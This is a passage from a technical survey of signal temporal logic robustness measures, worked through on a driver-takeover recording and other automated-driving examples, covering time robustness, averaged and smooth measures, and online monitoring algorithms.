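Fainekos and Pappas prove two guarantees about ρ. First, a trace meets the formula if ρ > 0 and violates it if ρ < 0. Second, if ρ is not zero, every trace whose signals differ from the recorded ones by less than |ρ| at every moment gets the same verdict as the recording.

In the takeover, the driver would therefore still meet the four-second deadline and miss the three-second one if every torque reading were wrong by up to 0.59 N·m. This assumes that the log records the request correctly.

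The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. It shows that a claim holds for predicates and that each rule preserves it. The claim about the sign holds for predicates because a positive margin means that the comparison holds. Negation reverses both the sign of the number and the verdict. A minimum is positive only if all its entries are positive, which matches "and", and a maximum is positive only if at least one entry is, which matches "or". G, F and U use only minima and maxima over many moments, so the same argument covers them.

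To prove the guarantee about disturbances, suppose that a disturbance changes every predicate's margin by at most ε at every moment. A change of sign does not affect the size of a difference. Minima satisfy

|min(a₁, a₂) − min(b₁, b₂)| ≤ max(|a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|),

and the same inequality holds for maxima. If no entry in a list moves by more than ε, its smallest and largest entries cannot move by more than ε either. The bound therefore carries over from the predicates to the whole formula, whose robustness changes by at most ε. If ε is smaller than |ρ|, the robustness cannot reach zero, so the sign and the verdict stay the same.

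This argument bounds changes in the margins, as Donzé and Maler do in their version of the guarantee. A sensor error changes the signals themselves, and the margin changes by the same amount only for simple predicates such as torque ≥ 2. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least two seconds, so f is the gap minus twice the speed. At 30 metres per second and a gap of 63 metres, the margin is 3 metres. If the true gap is 1 metre shorter than measured and the true speed is 1 metre per second higher, the margin falls by 1 + 2 = 3 metres, to zero. The tolerance for error in each raw signal is therefore 1, even though the margin is 3.

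*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that every predicate function f must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant L, changing the signals by at most δ changes f by at most Lδ. The formula's robustness ρ then also changes by at most Lδ, where L is the largest constant among its predicates, so the verdict survives signal errors smaller than |ρ|/L. For the two-second gap, L is 3. A braking distance v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration, has no single L for all speeds because it grows with the square of v, but L = 5 is enough for speeds up to 40 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

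The guarantee covers errors in the values of signals, not in their timing. If the driver had applied the same torques one second later, the torque at 6 seconds would have been 1.4 N·m and the driver would have missed the four-second deadline. The delay changes the value at 6 seconds by 1.2 N·m, which is more than the robustness of +0.6, so the missed deadline does not contradict the guarantee. Measures of robustness in time address such delays directly.

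A large enough robustness can also rule out violations between samples. Fainekos and Pappas show that a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal if the signal cannot move further between samples than the computed robustness, and if the samples are close enough together for the formula's time intervals. Suppose that a gap must always stay above a fixed limit and cannot shrink by more than 20 metres per second. With ten samples per second, it can shrink by at most 2 metres between samples, so a robustness of 2.5 metres on the samples shows that it never fell below the limit between them. Fainekos and Pappas warn that such bounds on a signal's rate of change can be very conservative.

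Similarly, if a disturbance can move a simulated car's signals by at most δ from those of an undisturbed run, and that run's robustness is greater than δ, then all the disturbed runs meet the formula too and need not be simulated. Finding δ requires a model of how disturbances build up, because a steady crosswind can push a car further off course every second. Das and colleagues compute a lower bound on a related quantity they call resilience, the largest disturbance a system can withstand from a given starting state while still meeting the formula. They have differential equations for their systems, but nobody has equations that reliably bound what a driver will do after a takeover request. The +0.6 N·m therefore does not show how the same driver would respond next time.

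### Why zero settles nothing

If the torque at 6 seconds had been exactly 2 N·m, the robustness for the four-second deadline would be 0. The trace would meet the requirement "torque ≥ 2" but violate "torque > 2", even though the robustness is the same for both. The subtraction gives the distance from the threshold but doesn't show whether a value equal to the threshold is allowed. A program that finds a robustness of 0 therefore has to evaluate the formula again with truth values to determine whether the trace meets the requirement.

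Some papers decide by convention how to treat ρ = 0. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, count a formula as satisfied whenever ρ ≥ 0, although their predicates have the form f(x) > 0 and are false when f(x) is zero. Under this convention, a formula with ρ = 0 and its negation would both count as satisfied, because negation only changes the sign of ρ. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* is more careful and treats a value of zero as inconclusive.

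A robustness of exactly 0 is unlikely for a continuous quantity, but a sensor that reports torque in steps of 0.1 N·m can easily produce one. A robustness of 0 also does not always mean that a small disturbance could change the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas consider the formula "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", which no signal can violate. If x is 0, both margins are 0, so the robustness is 0 even though no disturbance could change the verdict.

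### Distance and computed value

The literature uses "robustness" for two quantities. One is the robustness degree, which Fainekos and Pappas defined as a distance for sampled traces in 2006 and extended to continuous time in 2009. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any moment. If a trace meets the formula, its robustness degree is the distance to the nearest signals that violate it. If the trace violates the formula, its robustness degree is minus the distance to the nearest signals that meet it.

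This is the most natural meaning of "how far", but it requires knowing the set of all signals that meet the formula, which in general nobody can compute. Fainekos and Pappas therefore also gave recursive rules like those above and called the result the robustness estimate. In their version, a predicate's value is the distance from the current signal values to the nearest values at which the predicate switches between true and false. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) uses this version for traffic data.

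Donzé and Maler kept the recursion but replaced the distance in each predicate with the value of f. For the two-second gap above, their value is 3, while the distance is 1. Most tools now do the same, because evaluating f is easier than finding the nearest point where it changes sign. The terminology has since become inconsistent. *Unfolding Continuous Time*, for example, uses "robustness degree" for the computed value, not the distance.

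Even when every predicate's value is a true distance, the value computed for the whole formula can be smaller than the true distance to a violation. An example from Fainekos and Pappas can be read as a rule about a car's position, in metres to the right of the lane's centre. The car must always be in zone A, from −1 to 2, or in zone B, from −2 to 1. At the centre, the car is 1 metre from the nearest edge of each zone, so the rule for "or" gives max(1, 1) = 1. But if the car moves 1 metre to the left, it reaches the edge of zone A and is still 1 metre inside zone B. It has to move 2 metres in either direction to leave both zones, so the true distance is 2.

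The proof by Fainekos and Pappas shows where the difference comes from. To violate "A or B", a signal must violate both parts at once, and the nearest violations of each may lie in opposite directions. The nearest signal that violates both can therefore be farther away than the nearest violation of either part. The computed value can only err by underestimating the trace's tolerance.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the two quantities agree for traces that meet a formula built only from "and" and "always", and for traces that violate a formula built only from "or" and "eventually". The takeover requirement mixes these operators, but its values are also exact if the request is held fixed. Its only numerical predicate is a lower limit on torque, so reducing the torque at every sample by slightly more than 0.6 N·m violates the four-second deadline. By the guarantee, changes of less than 0.6 N·m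 at every sample cannot.

In principle, one can compute the exact distance for a finite sampled trace by listing every possible sequence of truth values for the predicates and keeping those that meet the formula. Fainekos and Pappas do this for a signal with two samples, but see little practical use in it. Two predicates give four combinations of truth values per sample, so a nine-sample trace has 262,144 possible sequences and a hundred-sample trace has about 10⁶⁰.

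The understatement does not invalidate a claim about tolerance, but it can mislead anyone who uses robustness to rank traces. In the lane example, a car 0.9 metres to the right of centre has a computed value of 1.1, its distance in metres from the nearest edge of zone A. It therefore ranks above the car at the centre, whose value is 1, although it is only 1.1 metres from a violation and the centred car is 2 metres away. Writing the rule as a single zone from −2 to 2 gives the correct values, 1.1 for the off-centre car and 2 for the centred one. Two formulas that give the same verdict on every trace can therefore assign different robustness to the same trace.

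## Other measures: time margins, averages and mixed units

Standard robustness depends on a single sample and, as the takeover recording showed, does not reflect how late a response was. It also takes the smaller of two margins even when one is in metres and the other in metres per second squared. Researchers have proposed measures for each of these defects, but most lack something the standard value provides.

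### Metres against metres per second squared

Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 20 metres and must never brake harder than 4 m/s². The table gives the smallest margin for each condition on two drives. It also gives the robustness of the whole requirement, calculated once with the gap in metres and once with the gap in kilometres.

| | Gap margin | Braking margin | Robustness, gap in m | Robustness, gap in km |
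|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 3 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Drive B | 1 m | 0.8 m/s² | 0.8 | 0.001 |

When the gap is measured in metres, braking determines both scores, and drive B scores higher. In kilometres, the gap determines them instead, and drive A scores higher. Both drives meet the requirement in either unit, so the change of units affects only the size of the margin and the ranking.

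In *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues measured how the choice of units can affect a search for violations. They used a model of an engine controller that must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 1% of its target for two seconds after the accelerator pedal moves by more than 10 degrees. With the pedal angle in degrees, a search guided by standard robustness found a violation. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, making the threshold 0.028. The robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100 iterations, however large a pedal step the search tried, and the search found no violation.

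One remedy is to rescale the signals, which makes the result depend on the ranges chosen for them instead of on their units. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) maps every signal to the range from −1 to 1 and halves the resulting margin, which amounts to dividing the original margin by the signal's full range. If the gap can run from 0 to 100 metres and the acceleration from −10 to 10 m/s², drive A's margins become 0.03 and 0.025, so braking determines the overall result. If the engineer allows for gaps of up to 200 metres, the gap's margin falls to 0.015 and the gap determines the result instead.

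The other remedy is to keep the margins separate. Ferrère and colleagues define a relative robustness, which measures the margin in some signals while holding others fixed. For drive A, this gives 3 metres for the gap with the acceleration fixed, and 0.5 m/s² for the braking with the gap fixed. This avoids having to decide how many metres equal one metre per second squared, but it no longer gives a single number for ranking the drives.

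### Separating the system from its inputs

Interface-aware STL applies the same idea to inputs and outputs. Its output robustness, already used for the takeover, holds the inputs fixed. When the pedal was declared as an input, the search that had stalled at 0.028 found a violation after 88 iterations.

The measures differed widely in another run of the engine model, where the pedal steps reached only 9.95 degrees and never triggered the requirement. The controller therefore passed without being tested, as indicated by an output robustness of +∞. Standard robustness was 0.08, the distance between the highest air-to-fuel ratio and its limit, which could be mistaken for a narrow pass. Input vacuity, the distance of the inputs from triggering the requirement, was 0.05 degrees.

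Ferrère and colleagues also tested an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell system for cars. One requirement had a yes/no flag as its trigger, and its standard robustness was either +0.5 or −0.5 for every combination of settings they mapped. Output robustness varied with the settings and showed which ones left a larger margin, but neither measure led the search to a violation of that requirement.

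Dividing signals into inputs and outputs is easy for a takeover, where the request is an input and the torque is an output. It is harder for the gap to the vehicle ahead, which both drivers affect. If the engineer declares the gap an output, the ego vehicle gets a better score when the vehicle ahead speeds away. If the gap is an input, a rule that only limits the gap has an infinite margin, and the score adds no information to the verdict.

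### How much later the driver could have responded

Donzé and Maler introduced time robustness in the same 2010 paper as their version of the standard measure. It replaces a predicate's distance from its threshold with the length of time for which the predicate keeps its truth value. Let χ(p, t) be +1 if predicate p is true at time t and −1 if it is false. Then

θ⁻(p, t) = χ(p, t) × (how long p has had this truth value, up to t)

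θ⁺(p, t) = χ(p, t) × (how long p keeps this truth value, from t on)

The other rules are the usual minima and maxima. The verdict stays the same if every predicate becomes true or false later by at most |θ⁻|. The same holds for changes that come earlier by at most |θ⁺|.

In the takeover recording, the torque is 1.4 N·m at 5 seconds and 2.6 N·m at 6 seconds. By linear interpolation, it crosses the 2 N·m threshold at 5.5 seconds, so the driver reacted 3.5 seconds after the request. The four-second window closes at 6 seconds, when the torque has been above the threshold for half a second. With the request held fixed, θ⁻ is therefore +0.5 seconds.

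For the three-second deadline, θ⁺ is the useful number. The window closes at 5 seconds, but the torque stays below the threshold for another half second, so θ⁺ is −0.5 seconds and the response came half a second too late. θ⁻ is −2 seconds only because the recording starts two seconds before the request.

These values depend on how the monitor interpolates between samples. If it holds each value until the next sample, as Yamaguchi and colleagues' library does, the torque crosses the threshold at 6 seconds and θ⁻ for the four-second deadline is 0. At one sample per second, a half-second margin is within the uncertainty of the recording.

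Time robustness can also understate the tolerance. If a driver pushed past 2 N·m only from 3.0 to 3.2 seconds, θ⁻ would be 0.2 seconds, the length of the push. But the same push could have come three seconds later and still met the deadline.

A log of events avoids this problem. Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, define the margin of a deadline as

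time of request + deadline − time of response.

This gives 2 + 4 − 5.5 = +0.5 seconds for the recorded driver, −0.5 seconds for the three-second deadline, and 3 seconds for the brief push. The margin provably cannot change by more than the sum of the timestamp errors, so the recorded driver still responded in time even if the clock was wrong by 0.2 seconds at both the request and the response. However, an event log records only that a response occurred, so someone must already have decided what torque counts as a response.

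When a car plans its path around a pedestrian, for example, events may come either early or late. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023), in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*, define a two-sided margin that allows some predicates to shift earlier while others shift later. They planned the path of a simulated vehicle that had to reach one zone between time steps 10 and 14 and another between steps 19 and 23. Maximising only the tolerance for running early gave a plan that could run 10 steps early but had no tolerance for delay. Maximising the two-sided margin gave a plan that tolerated 4 steps in either direction, but computing it took 12.4 seconds instead of 3.0.

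### Errors in value and time together

The takeover has a margin of 0.6 N·m if the timing is exact, or 0.5 seconds if the torque is exact, but not both at once. If the response came 0.25 seconds later, the torque at the deadline would be 2.3 N·m, which leaves 0.3 N·m for sensor error. In general, a delay of δ seconds leaves a torque margin of 0.6 − 1.2δ N·m.

Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, use this trade-off as the measure. They consider all pairs (ΔX, ΔT) for which the trace still meets the formula after any disturbance of its values by up to ΔX combined with any time shift of each signal by up to ΔT. Their spatiotemporal robustness is the set of those pairs in which neither number can increase without the other decreasing. For the takeover, with continuous time, this set is the straight line from (0.6 N·m,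 0 s) to (0 N·m, 0.5 s).

Donzé and Maler had already suggested fixing a margin in value, computing the remaining time margin, and repeating this for other value margins. Schön and Lindemann add rules for combining the resulting curves. They compute a curve for every predicate at every relevant moment, then apply versions of minimum and maximum that work on whole curves. The result may understate the tolerance but never overstates it. The method does not measure how severe a violation is, because a trace that violates the formula has no such pairs of value and time margins.

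They tried the method on a simulated flight of an F-16 fighter jet with three requirements: avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threat corridor in time, and climb above a given altitude by a deadline. The climb had the least room for errors in position for time shifts below 30 steps, and the threat corridor had the least from 30 steps on. Standard robustness corresponds to the point on the curve with no time shift, so it would have identified only the climb as critical.

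Their driving example is a scene from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, in which a vehicle passes a crossing moments before a pedestrian steps into the road. The requirement is that the two stay at least 1 metre apart. The tolerance for errors in position fell almost linearly as the allowed time shift grew, but the slope was not proportional to the relative speed of the vehicle and the pedestrian. With the pedestrian's position fixed on the pavement, the curve was no longer straight. The computation took 0.67 seconds, so the calculation is feasible on real trajectories, although one scene cannot show how such margins vary in traffic.

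### Averages and smooth approximations

Averages reduce the dependence on a single sample. For "always", Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta replace the minimum of N rescaled margins a₁, …, a_N with

((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂) ⋯ (1 + a_N))^(1/N) − 1

if all the margins are positive. Otherwise they add up the negative margins and divide by N. For "eventually", they add up the positive margins and divide by N, provided there is at least one.

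If the torque can range from −10 to 10 N·m, a margin of 0.6 N·m is divided by 20 N·m to give 0.03. The four-second window in the takeover contains five samples, and only the last has a positive margin, so F[0,4] torque ≥ 2 scores 0.03/5 = 0.006. An earlier response scores higher. A driver who reached 2.6 N·m one second after the request and held it would have four samples with that margin and score 0.024.

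This advantage almost disappears when the average covers the whole requirement. A request starts at only one of the five moments that G[0,4] checks. At the other four, the implication is true whatever the driver does, and each scores at least 0.5. The recorded driver gets 0.388 and the faster one 0.395. Averaging therefore makes more sense for the response alone than for a formula with a rare trigger.

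Averages can also understate a short but severe violation. Suppose one drive has a rescaled margin of −0.4 at one sample out of 100 and positive margins elsewhere, while another has −0.01 at all 100. If positive margins count as zero, the first drive scores −0.004 and the second −0.01, so the second ranks as worse even though the first may contain a collision.

The sign of the average still shows whether the specification is satisfied, because the formula for "always" yields a positive number only if every margin is positive. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) replaces the sums with integrals over time and keeps this property. But the size of the average no longer measures how large a disturbance the signal can tolerate. The same is true of the generalized mean, a later family of measures with an adjustable exponent that sets the weight of the smallest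 margins. With one common setting, margins of 0.1 and 0.9 joined by "and" score √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, but a disturbance of just over 0.1 can violate the specification. As *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) notes, the extreme settings depend only on the most critical moment or condition, and the measure's developers recommend them for safety-critical uses.

Smooth approximations serve a different purpose. A program that plans a car's path can improve it step by step by following the slope of the robustness, but the slope of a minimum or maximum depends on one sample and can jump when another sample takes over. A common substitute for the maximum is

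(1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βa_N)),

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. The corresponding soft minimum reverses the signs of the margins and of the result.

This approximation can get the verdict wrong. With the three-second deadline, the torque margins in the window are −2, −1.8, −1.5 and −0.6 N·m. The true maximum is −0.6, but the approximation gives +0.07 for β = 1, as if the driver had responded in time, and −0.60 for β = 10. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) uses different approximations, for which a positive value always means that the trace meets the formula. A trace that meets the formula may still score zero or less, though this error vanishes as the approximation becomes closer. The sparsemax measure in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* never exceeds the standard robustness, so a positive score is also a valid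 tolerance.

### Limits on total time

Some requirements apply to a total duration, such as the limit of 12 seconds with the eyes off the road in any minute. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator for them. The formula C^τ[a,b] φ is true if φ holds for at least τ time units, not necessarily in a row, between a and b. An upper limit can be expressed as a lower limit on the opposite condition. With one sample per second, the 12-second limit means that the eyes must be on the road in at least 48 of 60 samples, which is written as C^48[0,59] eyes on road for each minute.

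The robustness of C^τ[a,b] φ is the τ-th largest margin in the window. From 4 to 8 seconds, the torque margins in the takeover are −1.5, −0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1 N·m. Requiring at least 2 N·m at three or more of these five samples gives a robustness of +0.6, the third largest margin, and requiring it at four or more gives −0.6. The operator is the same as F if τ is 1, and the same as G if τ is the number of samples. Chen and colleagues prove that the sign and the tolerance keep their usual meaning.

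Chen and colleagues applied the logic to simulated electricity grids and to an artificial pancreas, a system that doses insulin automatically. One rule allowed a patient's blood sugar to be too high for less than a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. In one simulated day, it was too high for three periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. These added up to 380 minutes, so the monitor detected a violation during the third period, although no single period was long enough to break the rule. Short glances away from the road can add up in the same way, but the researchers did not test drivers.

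The robustness of this operator is a margin in the underlying signal rather than in time, so for a yes/no signal such as "eyes on road" it does not show how many seconds the driver had left. Recording the running total of seconds spent looking away as an extra signal provides that margin. Under the rule "total ≤ 12", a driver who looked away for 9 seconds has a robustness of 3 seconds.

### Choosing a measure

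| Question | Suitable measure | Does a nonzero score's sign give the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong could the torque readings be? | Standard robustness | Yes |
| How much later could the driver have responded? | Time robustness | Yes |
| How much sensor error and delay could occur together? | Spatiotemporal robustness | There is no sign: a trace that violates the formula has no pairs |
| How well did the system respond to the inputs it received? | Output robustness | Yes |
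| How strong was the response, and for how much of the window? | An average, applied to the response alone | Yes |
| How should a planner change a path to improve it? | A smooth approximation | Not always |
| Did a condition hold for long enough in total? | Cumulative-time STL | Yes |
| How many seconds of a time allowance remain? | Standard robustness on a running total | Yes |

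## Computing the result on logs and in a moving vehicle

The takeover recording has nine samples, few enough to evaluate by hand. An hour of driving at 100 samples per second has 360,000. For a single F operator with a four-second window, a program that searched the window from scratch at each sample would make about 144 million comparisons. The algorithm in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) needs at most two comparisons per sample, or 720,000 in total.

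### From the formula to a number

The program first parses the formula into a tree. For G[0,4](request starts → F[0,4] torque ≥ 2), the root is G[0,4], with the implication below it. The implication has two branches. One is the trigger, "request starts", and the other is F[0,4], with the predicate torque ≥ 2 below it. The program then works from the leaves to the root and computes a robustness signal for every node. It needs a value for each moment, not only for time 0, because an operator higher up may use any of them.

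For the takeover recording, this produces the rows of the earlier robustness table. The root's value at time 0 is the final result, +0.6 N·m.

Most of the computation goes into the windows of G and F. For these, Donzé and colleagues adapted a method that Daniel Lemire published in 2006. The program keeps a short list of the samples that could still be the maximum of the current window or a later one. When a new sample arrives, the program deletes every listed sample that is no larger than the new one, because the new one will also stay in the window longer. It also deletes the oldest listed sample once the window has moved past it. The first sample on the list is then always the maximum of the current window.

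In the takeover recording, the torque never falls, so the list always contains only the newest sample. Suppose instead that after 6 seconds the driver relaxed slightly, applying 2.4 N·m at 7 seconds and 2.5 N·m at 8 seconds.

| Window (s) | Newest margin (N·m) | Samples on the list | Maximum (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −1.5 | 4 s | −1.5 |
| 1 to 5 | −0.6 | 5 s | −0.6 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.6 | 6 s | 0.6 |
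| 3 to 7 | 0.4 | 6 s, 7 s | 0.6 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.5 | 6 s, 8 s | 0.6 |

The sample at 7 seconds stays on the list until the larger one at 8 seconds replaces it. The program adds each sample to the list once and removes it at most once, so the computing time does not depend on the length of the window. For G, the program does the same with minima.

"Until" takes more work, and Donzé and colleagues replace it with simpler operators:

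φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ = F[a,b] φ₂ ∧ G[0,a](φ₁ U φ₂),

where U without an interval has no time limit. They prove that both sides have the same robustness, not only the same truth value. The proof relies on the stricter definition of "until", under which φ₁ must still hold at the moment φ₂ becomes true. Under the looser definition, a trace in which φ₂ always holds and φ₁ never does would satisfy the right-hand side but, if a is greater than 0, not the left.

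The total running time is at most proportional to

|φ| · dʰ · |w|,

where |φ| is the size of the formula, |w| is the number of samples and d is a constant. The exponent h is the largest number of "and" and "until" operators on any path through the tree, with G and F counted as forms of "until". The time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the recording, but it can grow exponentially with the depth of the formula. This happens because the algorithm draws straight lines between samples. Where two such lines cross, their minimum has a corner, and the program has to store an extra point there.

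Donzé and colleagues constructed formulas for which the number of points doubles each time h grows by three. With random signals and formulas, the number grew by an average factor of about 1.12 per level. They expect less trouble in practice, because deeply nested formulas are hard to understand and so people seldom write them. In their tests, a formula of size 50 took about 2.5 seconds on 100,000 samples. A program that evaluates formulas only at the recorded samples avoids the growth in points because it never adds any.

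### Bounds on the result during a drive

During a drive, a monitor can often only bound the result. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every robustness value the trace could still have. They use the exact margin for each sample that has arrived and the full range of margins the signal allows for each future sample. They then apply the usual minima and maxima to the lower and upper ends separately.

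If the torque can only lie between 0 and 10 N·m, the margin for torque ≥ 2 lies between −2 and 8. The takeover requirement then has these bounds:

| After the sample at (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible robustness | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Highest possible robustness | +∞ | +∞ | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.6 |

For the first two samples, the upper end is +∞ because the request may never come. After 3 seconds, the lower end is still −2 because another request could start at 4 seconds and the driver could let go of the wheel for the next four seconds. After 4 seconds, no further request can affect the result, and the driver has already applied 0.5 N·m, so the result cannot fall below −1.5. When the window closes at 6 seconds, two seconds before the formula's horizon, the robustness is exactly 0.6.

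The monitor can give a verdict as soon as both ends of the interval have the same sign. If the driver had reached 3 N·m at 4 seconds, the interval would have been [1, 8], and the driver would certainly have met the requirement, although the final margin would still have been unknown. A violation takes longer to establish because the method allows the torque to jump to 10 N·m at the next sample, so the upper end cannot become negative until the deadline has passed.

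The library by Yamaguchi and colleagues, RTAMT, uses a simpler method for online monitoring. It rewrites the formula in terms of the past and evaluates it once the whole horizon is over. The takeover requirement becomes

H[0,4](O[4,4] request starts → O[0,4] torque ≥ 2).

Here H[0,4] means "at every moment in the last four seconds", O[4,4] means "exactly four seconds ago" and O[0,4] means "at some moment in the last four seconds". At 8 seconds this formula gives +0.6, the same number the interval method gave two seconds earlier. With either method, a monitor of the recorded signals can report a missed deadline only after the driver has missed it, so an earlier warning requires predicted signals.

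Some formulas have no time limits. A program can monitor "the gap is always safe" over a drive of unknown length by storing only the smallest margin so far. Deshmukh and colleagues also show that "always eventually φ", without time limits, has the same robustness on a partial trace as φ at the latest sample. A driver who had not held the wheel for an hour would therefore satisfy "always eventually holds the wheel" by holding it at the latest sample, so such a requirement needs a deadline to be useful.

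Early verdicts also save simulation time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method on an industrial model of a diesel engine, which took five seconds to simulate one second of operation. For one requirement, the monitor could stop 801 of 1,000 simulations early, which cut the total time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. For another it could stop none, and the total time rose by less than 0.2%.

They also ran the monitor on students' solutions from an online robotics course, where it reduced the simulation time of one test by 24%. The paper reports that monitoring took under 1% of simulation time, but its figures for one of the nine tests show about 1,500 seconds of monitoring for 253 minutes of simulation, or 10%. Recomputing everything at each sample would have taken 19,000 seconds.

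A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it has a model of the system. In *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) calculate in advance the states from which a system can still complete its task. Their monitor reports a violation as soon as the system leaves this set, even if the deadline is far off, and it skips measurements that could not affect the verdict. In their example, a factory robot must reach a charging station within 10 minutes without hitting a conveyor. When the robot is more than two minutes from any conveyor, the sensors can stay off for two minutes. But the method needs the system's equations of motion and formulas without nested temporal operators, and the takeover meets neither condition.

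### Gaps between samples and differences between clocks

These algorithms compute the robustness of the recording, which may differ from that of the drive. Interpolation between samples is one source of error. Donzé and colleagues connect the samples with straight lines, while Deshmukh and colleagues hold each value until the next sample, as RTAMT does. With a deadline of 3.7 seconds, the takeover recording has a robustness of +0.24 with straight lines and −0.6 with held values.

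Linear interpolation suits a torque better than it suits a yes/no signal. If the log stores the request as 0 at 1 second and 1 at 2 seconds, a straight line between them reaches 0.5 at 1.5 seconds. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would start the four-second window half a second early. The window would then close at 5.5 seconds, when the interpolated torque reaches 2 N·m, and the robustness would fall from 0.6 to 0.

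No interpolation method can recover the exact time of an event between two samples. If the log records the request only once per second, a request logged at 2 seconds may have started at any time after 1 second. The torque passed 2 N·m at some time after 5 seconds and no later than 6. The delay therefore lies between 3 and 5 seconds, so the log is not enough to determine whether the driver met a four-second deadline.

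If no signal crosses its threshold and returns between two samples, the true delay differs from the logged delay by less than the sampling period Δ. The driver therefore certainly met the deadline d if the logged delay is at most d − Δ, and certainly missed it if the logged delay is at least d + Δ. At 100 samples per second, the result is uncertain only when the logged delay is less than 0.01 seconds from the deadline.

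In *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, Furia and Rossi (2009) use this kind of assumption to prove when verdicts on samples carry over to continuous time. They require every combination of truth values to last for at least a fixed time that depends on the sampling rate. They also adjust the formula when moving between continuous and sampled time, and their main results exclude nested temporal operators. A deadline requirement can still qualify because they already ask whether a formula holds at every moment, so the outermost G does not count as nesting.

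The trigger "request starts" does not qualify, because in continuous time a request starts at a single instant. At ten samples per second, an engineer could replace it with "a request started in the last 0.1 seconds". Even then, the torque must not cross its threshold within 0.1 seconds of this condition becoming true or false.

The request and the torque may also come from different computers whose clocks differ. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) assumes that a synchronisation protocol keeps all clocks within a known bound ε of each other. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) makes the same assumption, and its monitor returns "unknown" if the formula holds for some possible alignments of the clocks but not for others.

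With linear interpolation, the driver's response in the takeover recording comes 3.5 seconds after the request. If the two clocks differ by at most 0.3 seconds, the true delay was between 3.2 and 3.8 seconds, so the driver met the four-second deadline but missed the three-second one. If the clocks may differ by 0.6 seconds, the delay was between 2.9 and 4.1 seconds and both verdicts are unknown. The 2026 method, which covers part of STL, ran on systems with more than 50 components, so the number of clocks in a car need not be an obstacle, but no deadline verdict is certain without a known bound on the difference between clocks.

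### Monitoring what the perception software detects

A torque sensor measures torque more or less directly, but perception software has to estimate the positions of surrounding vehicles and pedestrians from camera, radar or lidar data. The monitor receives only these estimates. If the estimated gap to the vehicle ahead is wrong by half a metre, the robustness shows whether the error could change the verdict. It can be misleading if the software misses a vehicle altogether. For example, if the software loses the car ahead at 15 metres, the gap signal may jump to the next visible vehicle, 80 metres away. The robustness of "always keep a safe gap" is then calculated from the wrong vehicle, so it can be high even when the car ahead is dangerously close.

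In a simulation, engineers can compare the software's estimates with the true positions. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with a Toyota service robot. They wrote one requirement, based on true positions, that the robot not collide, and separate requirements for its perception, planning and control software. The perception requirement had the form G[0,7] F[0,5] error < 0.1 m, which allows brief errors of 0.1 m or more. When they deliberately made the planner produce a bad path, the robot hit a desk. The planner's requirement failed before the collision requirement, which suggested that the planner was the probable cause.

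The true positions of surrounding objects aren't known for an ordinary drive, but software can still check whether the detections are consistent with each other. STL is awkward for this because it assumes a fixed set of signals, but the number of detected objects changes from one camera frame to the next. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) therefore adds variables that stand for detected objects. According to *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025), engineers can use TQTL to assess perception software without ground-truth labels, which are the correct answers people mark in each frame.

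An extension called Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic, which Yang and Deshmukh, in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, describe, can also refer to the boxes that the software draws around objects. Its formulas can compare the areas of these boxes, their overlaps and the distances between them. If C(id) is the type of an object and P(id) is the software's confidence in the detection, a typical consistency requirement is

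for every id: (C(id) = pedestrian ∧ P(id) ≥ 0.8) → in the next frame (C(id) = pedestrian ∧ P(id) ≥ 0.6).

Pedestrians do not vanish within a fraction of a second, so a violation suggests a perception error unless the person left the picture or walked behind something. Yang and Deshmukh show six consecutive frames in which the software loses several pedestrians, partly because other objects hide them. They report that monitors based on their logic can detect such losses in advance, but give no error rates. A consistency check cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the software never detects or labels as a lamp post in every frame.

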